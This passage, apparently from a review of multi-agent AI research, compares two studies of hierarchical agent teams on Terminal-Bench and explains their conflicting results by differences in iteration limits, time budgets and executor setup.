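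Results disagree most clearly on terminal tasks. Centralized teams did 19% worse on Terminal-Bench in Kim and colleagues' study, while Ma and colleagues' audited harness raised the success rate on a later version. The studies used different models and task sets, but their hierarchies also differed. The three iterations allowed in Kim and colleagues' study are barely enough to open a file, edit it and run a test, whereas an executor in the audited harness had up to 30 minutes. Only one executor worked at a time, so no other worker was making conflicting changes to the same files.
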